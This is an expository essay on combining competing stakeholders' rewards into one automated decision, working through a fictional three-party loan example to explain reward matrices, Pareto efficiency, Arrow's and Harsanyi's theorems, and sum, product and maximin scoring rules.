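# Combining competing stakeholders' rewards into one decision: compromise functions and social choice

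## What does it mean to combine several parties' rewards into one decision?

A compromise function is a rule for making one decision on behalf of several parties who would each have decided differently. It takes every party's score for every available action and returns a single action, or occasionally a lottery over actions. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda studied the voting version of this problem in eighteenth-century France, and in the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow developed a general theory of how individual preferences can become a collective choice. The field is now called social choice theory, and Christian List traces its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory*. Economists who compare the welfare of whole societies and game theorists who study bargaining have added other rules. More recently, computer scientists have taken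 an interest because software now makes or recommends many decisions in which several people have a stake.

Lending is a good small example. The bank wants its money back with interest, and the applicant wants the loan. A financial regulator wants banks to stay solvent but also wants credit to reach people who have trouble getting it, so it may favor either granting or refusing a loan. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis et al., 2025), a proposal for automated decisions that affect several parties, uses lending as one of its two test cases. In its version, the decision-maker can grant the loan, grant a lower amount, or refuse, and the borrower may repay fully, partially or not at all. The loan records come from Lending Club, an American online lender.

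### From an application to a decision

The usual automated approach uses only a model's forecast of whether the applicant will repay, and the lender grants the loan if repayment is the most likely outcome. The procedure includes nobody's preferences, though somebody must have decided that repayment should determine who gets a loan. Vineis et al. keep the forecast and add preferences explicitly.

First, the outcome model estimates the probability of each outcome *o* under each action *a*, given the context *x*, which consists of the applicant's credit score, income, financial history and demographic attributes. The main experiment uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, but any model that outputs probabilities would work.

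A second set of models, one for each party, predicts rewards. A reward is a number from 0 to 1 for how much a party likes a given combination of action and outcome. With three parties, three actions and three outcomes, each application needs 27 rewards. Some combinations look odd, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay. In those cases, the outcome most naturally stands for what the applicant would have done with the loan, so a bank can assign a high reward to refusing a defaulter and a low one to refusing someone who would have paid.

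Nobody knows the outcome when the decision has to be made, so the third step averages over it. Party *i*'s expected reward for an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability times the party's reward for it:

E[Rᵢ(a | x)] = Σₒ P(o | x, a) · Rᵢ(a, o | x)

This reduces the 27 numbers to nine, which form the reward matrix, a table with one row for each party and one column for each action. Every row uses the same probabilities, so the matrix can represent how much the bank and the applicant each care about repayment, but not a disagreement between them about how likely it is.

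What remains is to get from nine numbers to one action, and that is the work of the compromise function. Vineis et al. build it from two parts. A scoring function S gives each action a single number on the basis of the reward matrix M, and a selection step takes the action with the highest score:

C(M) = argmaxₐ S(a, M)

Here "argmax" means the action with the highest score. The selection step can also be a softmax, which picks an action at random with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Higher-scoring actions are then chosen more often, but every action can still be chosen.

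Nearly all of the argument is about how to choose S. It could add up the rewards in an action's column, multiply them, take only the lowest, or measure how far each party falls short of the best reward it could have received. Vineis et al. try six such functions, which on their data tend to make approval rates more equal between groups but somewhat reduce accuracy. They also let the user rank the functions on past cases, using a weighted mix of measures such as accuracy, fairness and the bank's profit. This ranking is useful, but somebody still has to choose the weights, so the question of how to combine competing aims remains.

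### A reward matrix for one loan

A numerical example makes the method easier to judge. The numbers below describe a single risky applicant and are fictional, unrelated to the Lending Club records.

| Party | Grant | Grant a lower amount | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Applicant | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Regulator | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Take the top left cell. Suppose that, with the full loan, this applicant has a probability of 0.2 of repaying fully, 0.2 of repaying partially and 0.6 of repaying nothing, and that the bank's rewards for those outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0. Its expected reward for granting is then

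0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30

The other cells come about in the same way. A bank would get the 0.60 in the right-hand column if it gave a refusal a reward of 1 when the applicant would have repaid nothing, and 0 otherwise. The applicant's average of 1.00 requires a reward of 1 for every outcome, including default, because no reward exceeds 1. This applicant wants the loan and, as far as the matrix shows, doesn't mind what happens afterwards. Vineis et al. test a similar applicant, who values approval however likely repayment is, in a stricter variant of their reward settings.

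Deciding alone, the bank would refuse the loan. The applicant and the regulator would each grant it in full, though the regulator only narrowly prefers this. The forecast-only procedure would also refuse, because non-repayment is the most likely outcome. So for this applicant, a system with no explicit preferences selects the action the bank most prefers.

### Pareto efficiency

A compromise should at least be Pareto efficient, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An action is Pareto efficient if no other action is better for at least one party and worse for none. Paying the lower amount promptly gives rewards of 0.45 to the bank, 0.60 to the applicant and 0.60 to the regulator. Suppose the bank could also pay it after a pointless month's delay, for rewards of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. The delayed payment is inefficient, and all three parties can agree to rule it out because each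 does better with prompt payment.

All three original actions are efficient. Moving from refusal to the lower amount reduces the bank's reward by 0.15, and moving from there to the full loan reduces it by another 0.15. Moving in the other direction reduces the applicant's reward, first by 0.40 and then by 0.50. The regulator's rewards could not have changed this result. When two parties rank the actions in exactly opposite orders, with no ties, any switch hurts one of them, so every action remains efficient no matter how many other parties are added or what their rewards are.

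List's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two ways social choice theorists have tried to build a whole ranking from unanimity. Under the Pareto dominance procedure, one option ranks above another only if everybody prefers it. Under the Pareto extension procedure, one option ranks at least as high as another unless everybody prefers the other. In the loan example, the first procedure leaves every pair of actions unranked and the second ties all three, so the loan officer can't use either to choose an action.

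Efficiency is still worth requiring, partly because it is surprisingly easy to lose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem, in which developers train a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. A single learned score has to represent all the judges. The survey includes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, the fitted score can rank one response below another even when every judge prefers the first. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and other comparisons can count for more in the overall fit than the unanimous one.

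Efficiency is easier to guarantee when a compromise function works on an explicit matrix of the parties' rewards. If the function's score rises whenever any party's reward rises, the highest-scoring action is efficient according to the numbers in the matrix, though those numbers may be wrong.

### Rankings and numerical rewards

The bank ranks the actions, from best to worst, as refuse, lower, grant. The applicant and the regulator both rank them grant, lower, refuse. Much of social choice theory uses only rankings like these, and on that basis the loan decision looks easy because granting beats each alternative by two votes to one.

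Rankings omit how strongly each party prefers one option to another. The regulator votes for the full loan over the lower amount because of a reward difference of 0.05, while the bank votes the other way because of a difference of 0.15. If the lower amount covered nearly everything a slightly different applicant needed, that applicant might give it 0.95 instead of 0.60. No ranking would change, so a procedure that uses only rankings would have to return the same answer. But the sum of the three rewards, which favoured the full loan over the lower amount by 1.95 to 1.65, would now favour the lower amount by 2.00 to 1.95.

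The numbers in a single row show the relative sizes of one party's gains and losses. The pipeline needs this information because it averages each party's rewards before combining them. By giving partial repayment a reward of 0.5, the bank treats a guaranteed partial repayment as exactly as good as a coin toss between full repayment and none. If it had chosen 0.9 instead, it would have ranked the outcomes the same way, but its expected reward for granting would have been 0.38.

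Comparing one row with another is more contentious. Saying that the applicant's loss of 0.40 on moving from the full loan to the lower amount is *larger* than the bank's gain of 0.15 requires a further assumption. This is an interpersonal comparison, and economists have argued for most of a century about whether such comparisons make sense. Arrow's view was that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied, in effect, that it depends on the purpose. Rankings may be all that a voting procedure should use, but a planner judging social welfare may be justified in using comparable measures of how well off people are. Putting every reward on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the rows look comparable, but it doesn't establish that a full point for the bank matters as much as a full point for the applicant.

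Using only rankings also has a drawback. List's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey about choices between two options. Majority rule is sure to maximise total utility when everyone has the same amount at stake, but when stakes differ, each vote must be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. Between granting and refusing, the bank has 0.30 at stake, the applicant 0.90 and the regulator 0.25, so here the majority also has more at stake. That could change even if all the rankings stayed the same. If the bank's rewards were 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00, and the other two parties' were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 each, the majority would still grant the loan, for a total reward of 0.04, when refusing would have given 1.00. The ratio between those totals is 25, and it would grow without limit as the majority's preferences became weaker. Computer scientists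 call the worst such ratio a rule can produce, given the information it uses, its distortion.

Comparisons can fail to distinguish apathy from bitter conflict. Suppose each person in a large population compares two options once. If nobody cares either way, each option wins about half the time. The same happens if the population consists of two equal camps with strong and opposite feelings. As Halpern and colleagues point out, no rule can respond differently to the two situations on that evidence, even if its designer wants to favour options with broad appeal. They also report that, under fairly mild assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one is enough to recover how preferences are distributed.

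### Conflicting interests and noisy estimates

So far the parties have scored the actions differently because they want different things. Scores can also differ because people make errors in estimating the same thing, which calls for different mathematics. Suppose the bank asks three credit analysts how likely the applicant is to repay in full, and they answer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging their answers is sensible because all three are estimating the same thing, and a fourth analyst would probably improve the estimate.

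Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic result here. It assumes that each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If members are worse than a coin toss, larger groups do worse. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann write that the main metaphysical assumption behind such results is that an objectively correct alternative exists.

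The bank's reward for granting the loan is 0.30 and the applicant's is 1.00. Each number measures how good the outcome is for that party, so neither is an estimate of a shared correct answer, and neither is their average. Adding a thousand more applicants would outvote the bank without bringing anyone closer to the truth about this loan. A rule for combining these scores therefore has to be defended by its fairness or by how well the parties do overall, rather than by its accuracy.

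The pipeline of Vineis et al. can pool both judgments of fact and conflicting interests, and it mostly keeps the two apart. The chance of repayment is a question of fact. The bank's rewards are too, more loosely, and the reward model has to estimate them from imperfect records (the experiments simulate this by adding random noise to the training rewards). Conflicting interests enter only when the parties' rewards are combined. A real party's score can mix its interests with its beliefs about the facts. A regulator's low score for granting a loan might reflect how much it minds bank failures, or it might reflect a private belief that this borrower will default. That belief belongs in the forecast.

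Standard training of language models from human feedback does not distinguish noise in people's judgements from differences in their values, and this is a large part of what Halpern and colleagues object to. The method treats the judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth, then fits one score to all of them. This has worked well on tasks where the judges mostly agree. Where they disagree because their values differ, the fitted score is a compromise function, whether or not anyone intended it to be. Under idealised conditions, it ranks the responses exactly as a Borda count would, an eighteenth-century voting method in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter places below it.

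## What can and cannot a rule for combining preferences do?

Majority rule and the Borda count both combine the parties' rankings into one group ranking, and each can fail. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule must fail in some way. Much of the later theory is about what extra information would help.

### Majority cycles

Majority rule works on the original loan application, where the full loan beats each alternative by two votes to one. It fails if two of the parties change their rankings. Suppose the applicant wants the loan to buy a delivery van. The lower amount wouldn't cover the van, so the applicant would rather be refused than end up with a debt and no van. Suppose also that the regulator now ranks the lower amount first and refusal last.

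| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Refuse | Lower amount | Grant |
| Applicant | Grant | Refuse | Lower amount |
| Regulator | Lower amount | Grant | Refuse |

The bank and the applicant prefer refusal to the lower amount. The bank and the regulator prefer the lower amount to the full loan. The applicant and the regulator prefer the full loan to refusal. Whichever option the loan officer chooses, there is another that two of the three parties prefer.

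Voting in rounds produces a winner but doesn't remove the cycle in the group's preferences. If the parties first choose between the lower amount and the full loan, the lower amount wins and then loses to refusal. If they first choose between refusal and the lower amount, the full loan wins in the end. If they first choose between the full loan and refusal, the lower amount wins in the end. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore pick the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow came to see this dependence on voting order as the main reason for wanting a group ranking without cycles.

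Cycles aren't very common in small groups. Three parties can rank three actions in 216 ways without ties, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. According to List's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the share grows with the number of voters and options if all combinations of rankings are equally likely, though real preferences often have more structure. In the original loan case, for example, the actions can be ordered by the amount lent, and each party likes an amount less the further it is from that party's favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that such "single-peaked" preferences never produce a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd. The van buyer's preferences are not single-peaked, because the middle amount is the worst for this applicant.

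### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed some properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. His rules take a ranking from each party and return a ranking for the group. (A related theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite covers rules that return only a winner, and concerns parties who misreport their preferences.) In their modern form, the conditions are these:

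- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings, including the van buyer's.
- Ordering: the answer is a ranking of all the actions, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every party prefers one action to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two actions depends only on how the parties rank those two.
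- Non-dictatorship: there is no party whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more actions and a finite number of parties greater than one. Majority rule satisfies every condition except ordering.

The Borda count fails independence. With the original rankings, the full loan gets four points (two each from the applicant and the regulator) and the lower amount gets three (one from each party). If the bank moves refusal from first place to second, below the lower amount, the lower amount gains a point and ties with the full loan at four, even though no party has changed how it ranks those two.

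Independence is probably the condition most open to doubt. Arrow defended it partly by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The *Arrow's Theorem* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a good reply by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. To rank Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, a rule satisfying independence can't use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot. Refusing the loan is likewise an available option for the loan officer, and the parties' views of it might reveal something about how strongly they feel.

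### Why the conditions force a dictator

The usual proof starts with a decisive group and shrinks it to one party. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one action to another, the overall ranking does too, whatever the other parties prefer. By weak Pareto, the group of all three parties is decisive.

The first step is to show that a party that wins one comparison against everybody else wins all of them. Suppose the rule ranks refusal above the lower amount when the bank prefers refusal and the other two parties prefer the lower amount. By independence, it does so whenever the parties divide in that way over those two actions. Now let the bank rank the actions refuse, lower, grant, and let the other two both put the lower amount first. Refusal ranks above the lower amount by assumption, and the lower amount ranks above the full loan because everyone prefers it. Since the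 ranking has no cycles, refusal must rank above the full loan. This holds however the other two parties rank refusal against the full loan, so the bank prevails on that pair. Repeating the argument with the actions in different roles covers every pair, and the argument also works for groups of parties.

The second step uses the majority cycle from the van buyer's case. Suppose the bank and the regulator together are decisive. Both prefer the lower amount to the full loan, so the lower amount ranks higher. Refusal has to go somewhere:

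- If it ranks above the full loan, the bank has won against both other parties, who prefer the full loan to refusal.
- If it doesn't, it ranks below the lower amount, and the regulator has won against both other parties, who prefer refusal to the lower amount.

In either case, one party has won a comparison alone and is therefore a dictator. The same argument applies to any other decisive pair, with the names exchanged. The step from all three parties to a pair uses a case in which the bank ranks the options refuse, lower, grant and the other two rank them lower, grant, refuse. By the same reasoning, either the bank alone or the other two together are decisive.

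Weakening the ordering condition does not help much. Gibbard showed that if strict preference must be transitive but ties need not be, the remaining rules give every member of some fixed group a veto. Restricting the rankings that can arise works better where the restriction is realistic. The other option is to give the rule more information than rankings.

### Rewards that nobody can compare

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using a reward matrix instead of rankings doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's result, even though the matrix contains more information. He let rules use numbers but required them to ignore any feature of the numbers that reflects only the choice of scale, just as a length is the same whether measured in inches or centimetres. A claim about how rewards can be compared then becomes a list of permitted rescalings, and a rule respects the claim if none of them changes the rule's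 ranking.

Suppose rewards show how strongly each party feels about its own options, but nobody can compare the bank's feelings with the applicant's. We can then multiply each party's row by any positive number and add any constant, choosing both separately for each party. Under this assumption, Arrow's conditions still leave only dictatorship.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give the algebra behind this in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. When a rule compares the lower amount with the full loan, independence allows it to use only two of the bank's numbers, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the bank's row by 4 and subtracting 0.9 turns these into 0.90 and 0.30. A suitable multiplier and constant can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so the rule can use only their order. The bank's reward for refusal would have fixed the scale, but independence excludes it. Setting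 each party's scale by its own best and worst actions makes the third action count again, but gives up independence.

### What each kind of comparison permits

Which rules are possible depends on which comparisons of rewards can be made. Three simple rules choose the action with the highest sum of rewards, the highest product, or the highest reward for the worst-off party (maximin). The next table shows whether each rule's choice changes when one row of the original matrix changes scale. Each cell gives the chosen action, followed by its score and the runner-up's.

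| Change to the matrix | Sum | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grant, 1.95 to 1.65 | Lower, 0.45 to 0.30 | Grant, 0.195 to 0.162 |
| Divide the applicant's row by 10 | Lower, 1.11 to 1.05 | Grant, 0.10 to 0.06 | Grant, 0.0195 to 0.0162 |
| Add 0.4 to the bank's row | Grant, 2.35 to 2.05 | Grant, 0.65 to 0.60 | Grant, 0.455 to 0.306 |
| Subtract 0.2 from the bank's row | Grant, 1.75 to 1.45 | Lower, 0.25 to 0.10 | Lower, 0.090 to 0.065 |

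**Comparable levels.** Maximin depends on which party is worse off, for instance on the bank at 0.30 being below the regulator at 0.65. In general, multiplying or shifting one party's row alone can change maximin's choice, but applying the same increasing transformation to all the rows cannot. Suppose every 1.00 in the matrix becomes 0.68 and the smaller numbers stay the same. The order of all nine entries is unchanged, and maximin still picks the lower amount. The sum, however, switches from the full loan to the lower amount, by 1.65 to 1.63.

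Maximin requires more than comparable reward levels. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that a rule that can compare only levels and must treat the parties alike has to judge each action by the reward at one fixed position in the ranking from worst-off to best-off. That position could be the worst-off, the middle or the best-off. Adding the condition that worse-off parties get at least as much weight as better-off ones selects the worst-off position, which gives maximin.

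Maximin also has a blind spot. If a new version of the lower amount raised the applicant's reward from 0.60 to 0.70 and changed nothing else, maximin would call the two versions equal, since the bank is at 0.45 in both. Leximin breaks such ties by looking at the second-worst-off party, then the third, and so on, and here it prefers the new version. Blackorby and Bossert state a theorem that singles it out. For three or more people, leximin is the only rule using just level comparisons that meets the following conditions:

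- It treats people alike.
- It counts a gain to anyone as an improvement if nobody loses.
- It ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect.
- It doesn't always favour the better-off in a conflict with the worse-off.

The drawback is that a tiny gain for the worst-off party can outweigh any loss to the others, as long as they remain better off than that party.

**Comparable gains.** Using a sum requires comparing one party's gain with another's loss, but not knowing which party is better off. Adding a constant to one party's row raises all three totals equally, so the choice stays the same, as the last two lines of the table show. Multiplying one party's row can change the choice, so any multiplier must be the same for every party. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only gains are comparable, Arrow's other conditions leave only weighted sums, though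 something else may decide ties. Treating the parties alike makes the weights equal.

Adding up rewards requires the sizes of the gains and losses, not just their order. Suppose a bigger loan would give the applicant a gain of 0.5 and the bank and the regulator a loss of 0.3 each. The losses total 0.6, so the loan should stay as it is. If the losses were 0.2 each, the loan should grow, even though the order of the gains and losses is the same. Roberts shows that a rule that uses only this order, and only for the two actions being compared, must add up the rewards of just two people with equal weight and ignore everyone else. The exact sizes have to come from comparisons with other options, so the usual argument for sums implicitly relies on some of the information that independence was supposed to exclude.

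**Comparable levels and gains together.** Being able to compare both levels and gains between people adds less than one might expect. Under conditions much like those for leximin, Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that only leximin and rules that follow the sum (except perhaps in ties) remain. Roberts explains part of the reason with an example. Suppose a rule is indifferent between giving two people (10, 10) and giving them (8, 14). Halving all the numbers and adding 5 shows that it must also be indifferent between (10, 10) and (9, 12). Doubling them and subtracting 10 shows the same for (10, 10) and (6, 18). The rule therefore can't tolerate mild inequality while objecting more to severe inequality. For that, the scale also needs a meaningful zero, which would allow, for example, adding up the square roots of the rewards.

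**Ratio scales without comparison.** If each party's zero has a fixed meaning but its unit is arbitrary and unrelated to anyone else's, we can multiply any party's row by any positive number without changing what it means. Dividing the applicant's row by 10 divides every product by 10, so the product rule makes the same choice. Subtracting 0.2 from the bank's row moves the zero and changes the choice.

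Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that products are essentially the only continuous rules that fit this case. The rule raises each party's reward to a fixed power and multiplies the results, and equal powers give the ordinary product. The result holds for positive rewards, and also for rewards of zero if the rule need only respect improvements that benefit everybody. When a reward is zero, the product can miss an improvement that benefits only one party. For example, if the bank's reward for an action is 0, the product stays at 0 even when the applicant's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9.

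If rewards can also be negative, the only rule left is a dictatorship. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result. The product rule also involves trade-offs between parties. With equal exponents, doubling one party's reward exactly offsets halving another's, and a designer still has to defend that trade-off.

A meaningful zero also permits a much cruder rule, which counts the parties who fall below a line. If the line is at 0.35, granting leaves the bank below it, refusing leaves the applicant below it, and the lower amount leaves nobody below it. Stretching one party's scale doesn't change the count as long as the line stays in place. List's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to measuring poverty by counting the poor, which ignores how poor they are.

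### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi made a separate argument for weighted sums that starts from risk instead of comparisons between people. He built a theory of social welfare from the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed (Mongin and Pivato, 2018).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The most contested condition is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, shouldn't reverse a preference between them. The person's preferences determine the numbers except for the choice of zero and unit. The bank's reward of 0.5 for partial repayment is one such number.

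Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of every party and of the decision-maker satisfy these conditions, and that the decision-maker is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the parties are. It follows that the decision-maker's number for any lottery is a weighted sum of the parties' numbers, plus a constant. If the decision-maker also prefers one lottery to another whenever some party does and no party prefers the other, the weights can all be positive.

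The proof represents each lottery by three numbers, the expected rewards of the bank, the applicant and the regulator. If two lotteries have the same three numbers, every party is indifferent between them, so the decision-maker must value them equally. The decision-maker's value therefore depends only on those numbers. If a fair coin decides between granting and refusing, each party's expected reward is halfway between its rewards for the two actions, which gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0.525. The decision-maker also evaluates lotteries by averages, so its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for granting and refusing. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of lotteries and every other probability, so the decision-maker's value must be a weighted sum of the three expected rewards plus a constant.

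Maximin, applied to expected rewards, violates Harsanyi's assumptions. It scores granting at 0.30, refusing at 0.10 and the coin toss at 0.45, so a decision-maker who follows it would rather toss the coin than take either action. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the toss's score is the average of the two actions' scores, so it can't exceed both. Some critics, beginning with Peter Diamond, think a fair decision-maker may have good reason to prefer the toss. Harsanyi's argument also holds only if all the parties agree on the probabilities.

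Harsanyi's assumptions support adding up rewards in some proportion, but don't determine how many of the applicant's points should count for one of the bank's. If we divide the applicant's row by 10 and multiply the applicant's weight by 10, the decision-maker's ranking stays the same. This is partly because the original theorem concerns a single fixed set of preferences, so the weights may depend on which numbers represent them. Mongin (1994) proved a version in Sen's framework, where the parties' preferences can vary while the weights stay the same, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections.

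### Do Harsanyi's numbers measure welfare?

The best-known objection is that nothing in the theorem connects the numbers it adds up, which come from choices between lotteries, with how well off anyone is. Sen complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015). The economist John Weymark later stated the objection formally, and the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection", according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

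Suppose some independent measure puts an applicant's welfare at 0 after a refusal, 0.36 with the lower amount and 1 with the full loan. The applicant is cautious, and considers the lower amount exactly as good as a 60% chance of the full loan and a 40% chance of refusal. The applicant's von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are therefore 0, 0.60 and 1, the square roots of the welfare figures. A bolder applicant with the same welfare figures might have the numbers 0, 0.36 and 1. A weighted sum of the parties' numbers would then give more support to the lower amount for the cautious applicant than for the bolder one, although both would benefit from it equally. A utilitarian who cares about total welfare has no obvious reason to accept this difference.

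Some replies draw on measurement theory. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are the only ones whose averages reproduce a person's choices between lotteries, so they aren't an arbitrary labelling of a ranking. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but argues that their proposal falls short as a normative case. This seems right to me, because the cautious applicant's numbers can measure preference well without showing how they relate to welfare.

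Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether a precise independent measure ever existed. Greaves argues that when early utilitarians wrote about "happiness" or "welfare", they hadn't settled which of several numerical scales they meant. If so, it is unfair to criticise Harsanyi for failing to match a quantity nobody had defined, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is one reasonable way of making the old idea precise. On this view, the figure of 0.36 in the example needs its own defence. Anyone who thinks that pleasures and hardships already have a definite intensity will find this hard to accept.

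Fleurbaey and Mongin instead build the independent measure into the argument. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up welfare in the classical way, and then bring in risk. If the observer also satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, the sum of welfare and the weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers must rank the certain outcomes identically. When the outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if the two sets of numbers match, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The result is useful, but using Harsanyi's theorem this way to argue for utilitarianism assumes some utilitarianism at the outset. The result also rules out the cautious applicant in the example, which a critic could take as a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

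### What a designer has to claim

The scoring functions that Vineis et al. compare rely on different assumptions about the reward matrix. A designer who adds up the rewards either assumes that a point for the bank is worth as much as a point for the applicant or sets weights to correct for the difference. A designer who uses maximin assumes that a bank at 0.45 is worse off than an applicant at 0.60. The product rule requires a zero with a definite meaning for each party. Good results on past cases can't show that these assumptions hold, because the results depend on weights that somebody chose.

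Which claim one can defend depends on what the rewards measure. If they measure private feelings, comparisons are difficult. If they measure how far each party gets what it wants, comparisons are easier but not necessarily fair. List's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a modest person who is content with cheap food and someone who is satisfied only by caviar. According to the entry, it is doubtful that fairness lets us treat them as equally well off when each gets what they want. Incomes, resources and basic abilities are easier to compare, although it isn't obvious how to compare a bank's resources with an applicant's.

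Designers often weigh one stakeholder's interests against another's without noticing. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function, the quantity a machine learning system is trained to minimise, can act as a rule for combining preferences. A developer who adds the bank's loss to half of the applicant's treats one unit of the bank's loss as equal to two of the applicant's, perhaps only because training ran more smoothly that way.

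Rough comparisons of people's well-being can still be useful. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of all the other Romans, even if nobody can put a number on either. Sen proposed ranking one action above another only if it comes out ahead under every exchange rate between people's well-being that seems reasonable. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops related rules and finds that even very weak assumptions can rule out most of the options. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, propose using the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit.

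For the original loan, Sen's method selects the full amount if one party's point is never worth as much as three of another's. If the loan is reduced to the lower amount, the bank gains 0.15, but the applicant and the regulator lose a combined 0.45. If it is refused, the bank gains 0.30, but the others lose a combined 1.15. Within that limit on exchange rates, the full loan has the highest weighted sum, so a loan officer who wants to maximise that sum can grant it without claiming that everyone's points are equal. If a point for the bank might be worth four of anyone else's, reasonable exchange rates give different rankings and the method leaves the choice open.

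## How do rules based on the total, the product and the worst-off party choose?

Suppose a designer accepts that the three rows of the loan matrix are fully comparable, with a common unit and a common zero. There are still several sensible ways to turn a column of three numbers into a score, and they can lead to different decisions.

| Score | Grant | Lower amount | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
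| Sum | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.10 | Grant |
| Product | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.024 | Grant |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Lower amount |

Refusal comes last on all three scores. Sorted from lowest to highest, regardless of who receives them, the rewards from refusal are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60. Those from lending the lower amount are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.60, which are at least as high in every position. Any rule that treats the parties alike, and counts a gain to anyone as an improvement if nobody loses, must therefore prefer the lower amount to refusal. Refusal is Pareto efficient only because Pareto efficiency never compares one party's reward with another's. The remaining dispute is whether to lend the full amount or the lower amount.

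### The sum

The sum rule adds up an action's column:

S(a) = Σᵢ E[Rᵢ(a | x)]

The moral idea behind maximising the total, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is that an extra point matters equally whoever gets it. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) observe in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* that managers often use this rule implicitly. For example, a call centre uses it when minimising the total cost of delays, as does a transplant programme when maximising the total years of healthy life gained.

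Four axioms narrow the field, according to Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*:

- Anonymity: exchanging two parties' rewards makes no difference.
- Unanimity: an action that is better for everybody ranks higher.
- Separability: if a party gets the same reward from two actions, the size of that reward doesn't affect how they compare.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving reward from a better-off party to a worse-off one never makes an action worse, provided the total stays the same and the gap between them narrows.

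Several rules satisfy all four properties. Under mild technical assumptions, the sum is the only one that also satisfies zero independence, which means that adding a constant to one party's rewards for every action leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, the decision is the same whether the bank measures its profit from zero or from last year's level.

The sum ignores who gets what. In Endriss's example, it ranks 101 for one person and 0 for another above 50 for each. In organ allocation, maximising total quality-adjusted life-years can likewise disadvantage patients who would gain fewer of them from a transplant, as Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) note in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*.

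A utilitarian can reply that the example sounds worse than it is because people read the numbers as money. If 101 and 50 were pounds, and each person valued money at its square root, the unequal split would be worth about 10 in total and the equal split about 14, so maximizing the sum would mean choosing the equal split. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to the kidney patients, whose life-years are already supposed to measure what matters.

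Another reply is that one party can compensate another. Suppose the bank can charge a higher interest rate on the full loan, which moves 0.20 of reward from the applicant to the bank. The rewards become 0.50 for the bank, 0.80 for the applicant and 0.65 for the regulator, and all three are better off than with the lower amount. When such payments are possible, it makes sense to choose the largest total first and divide it afterwards. Bertsimas and colleagues call the sum the only admissible criterion of efficiency in such cases.

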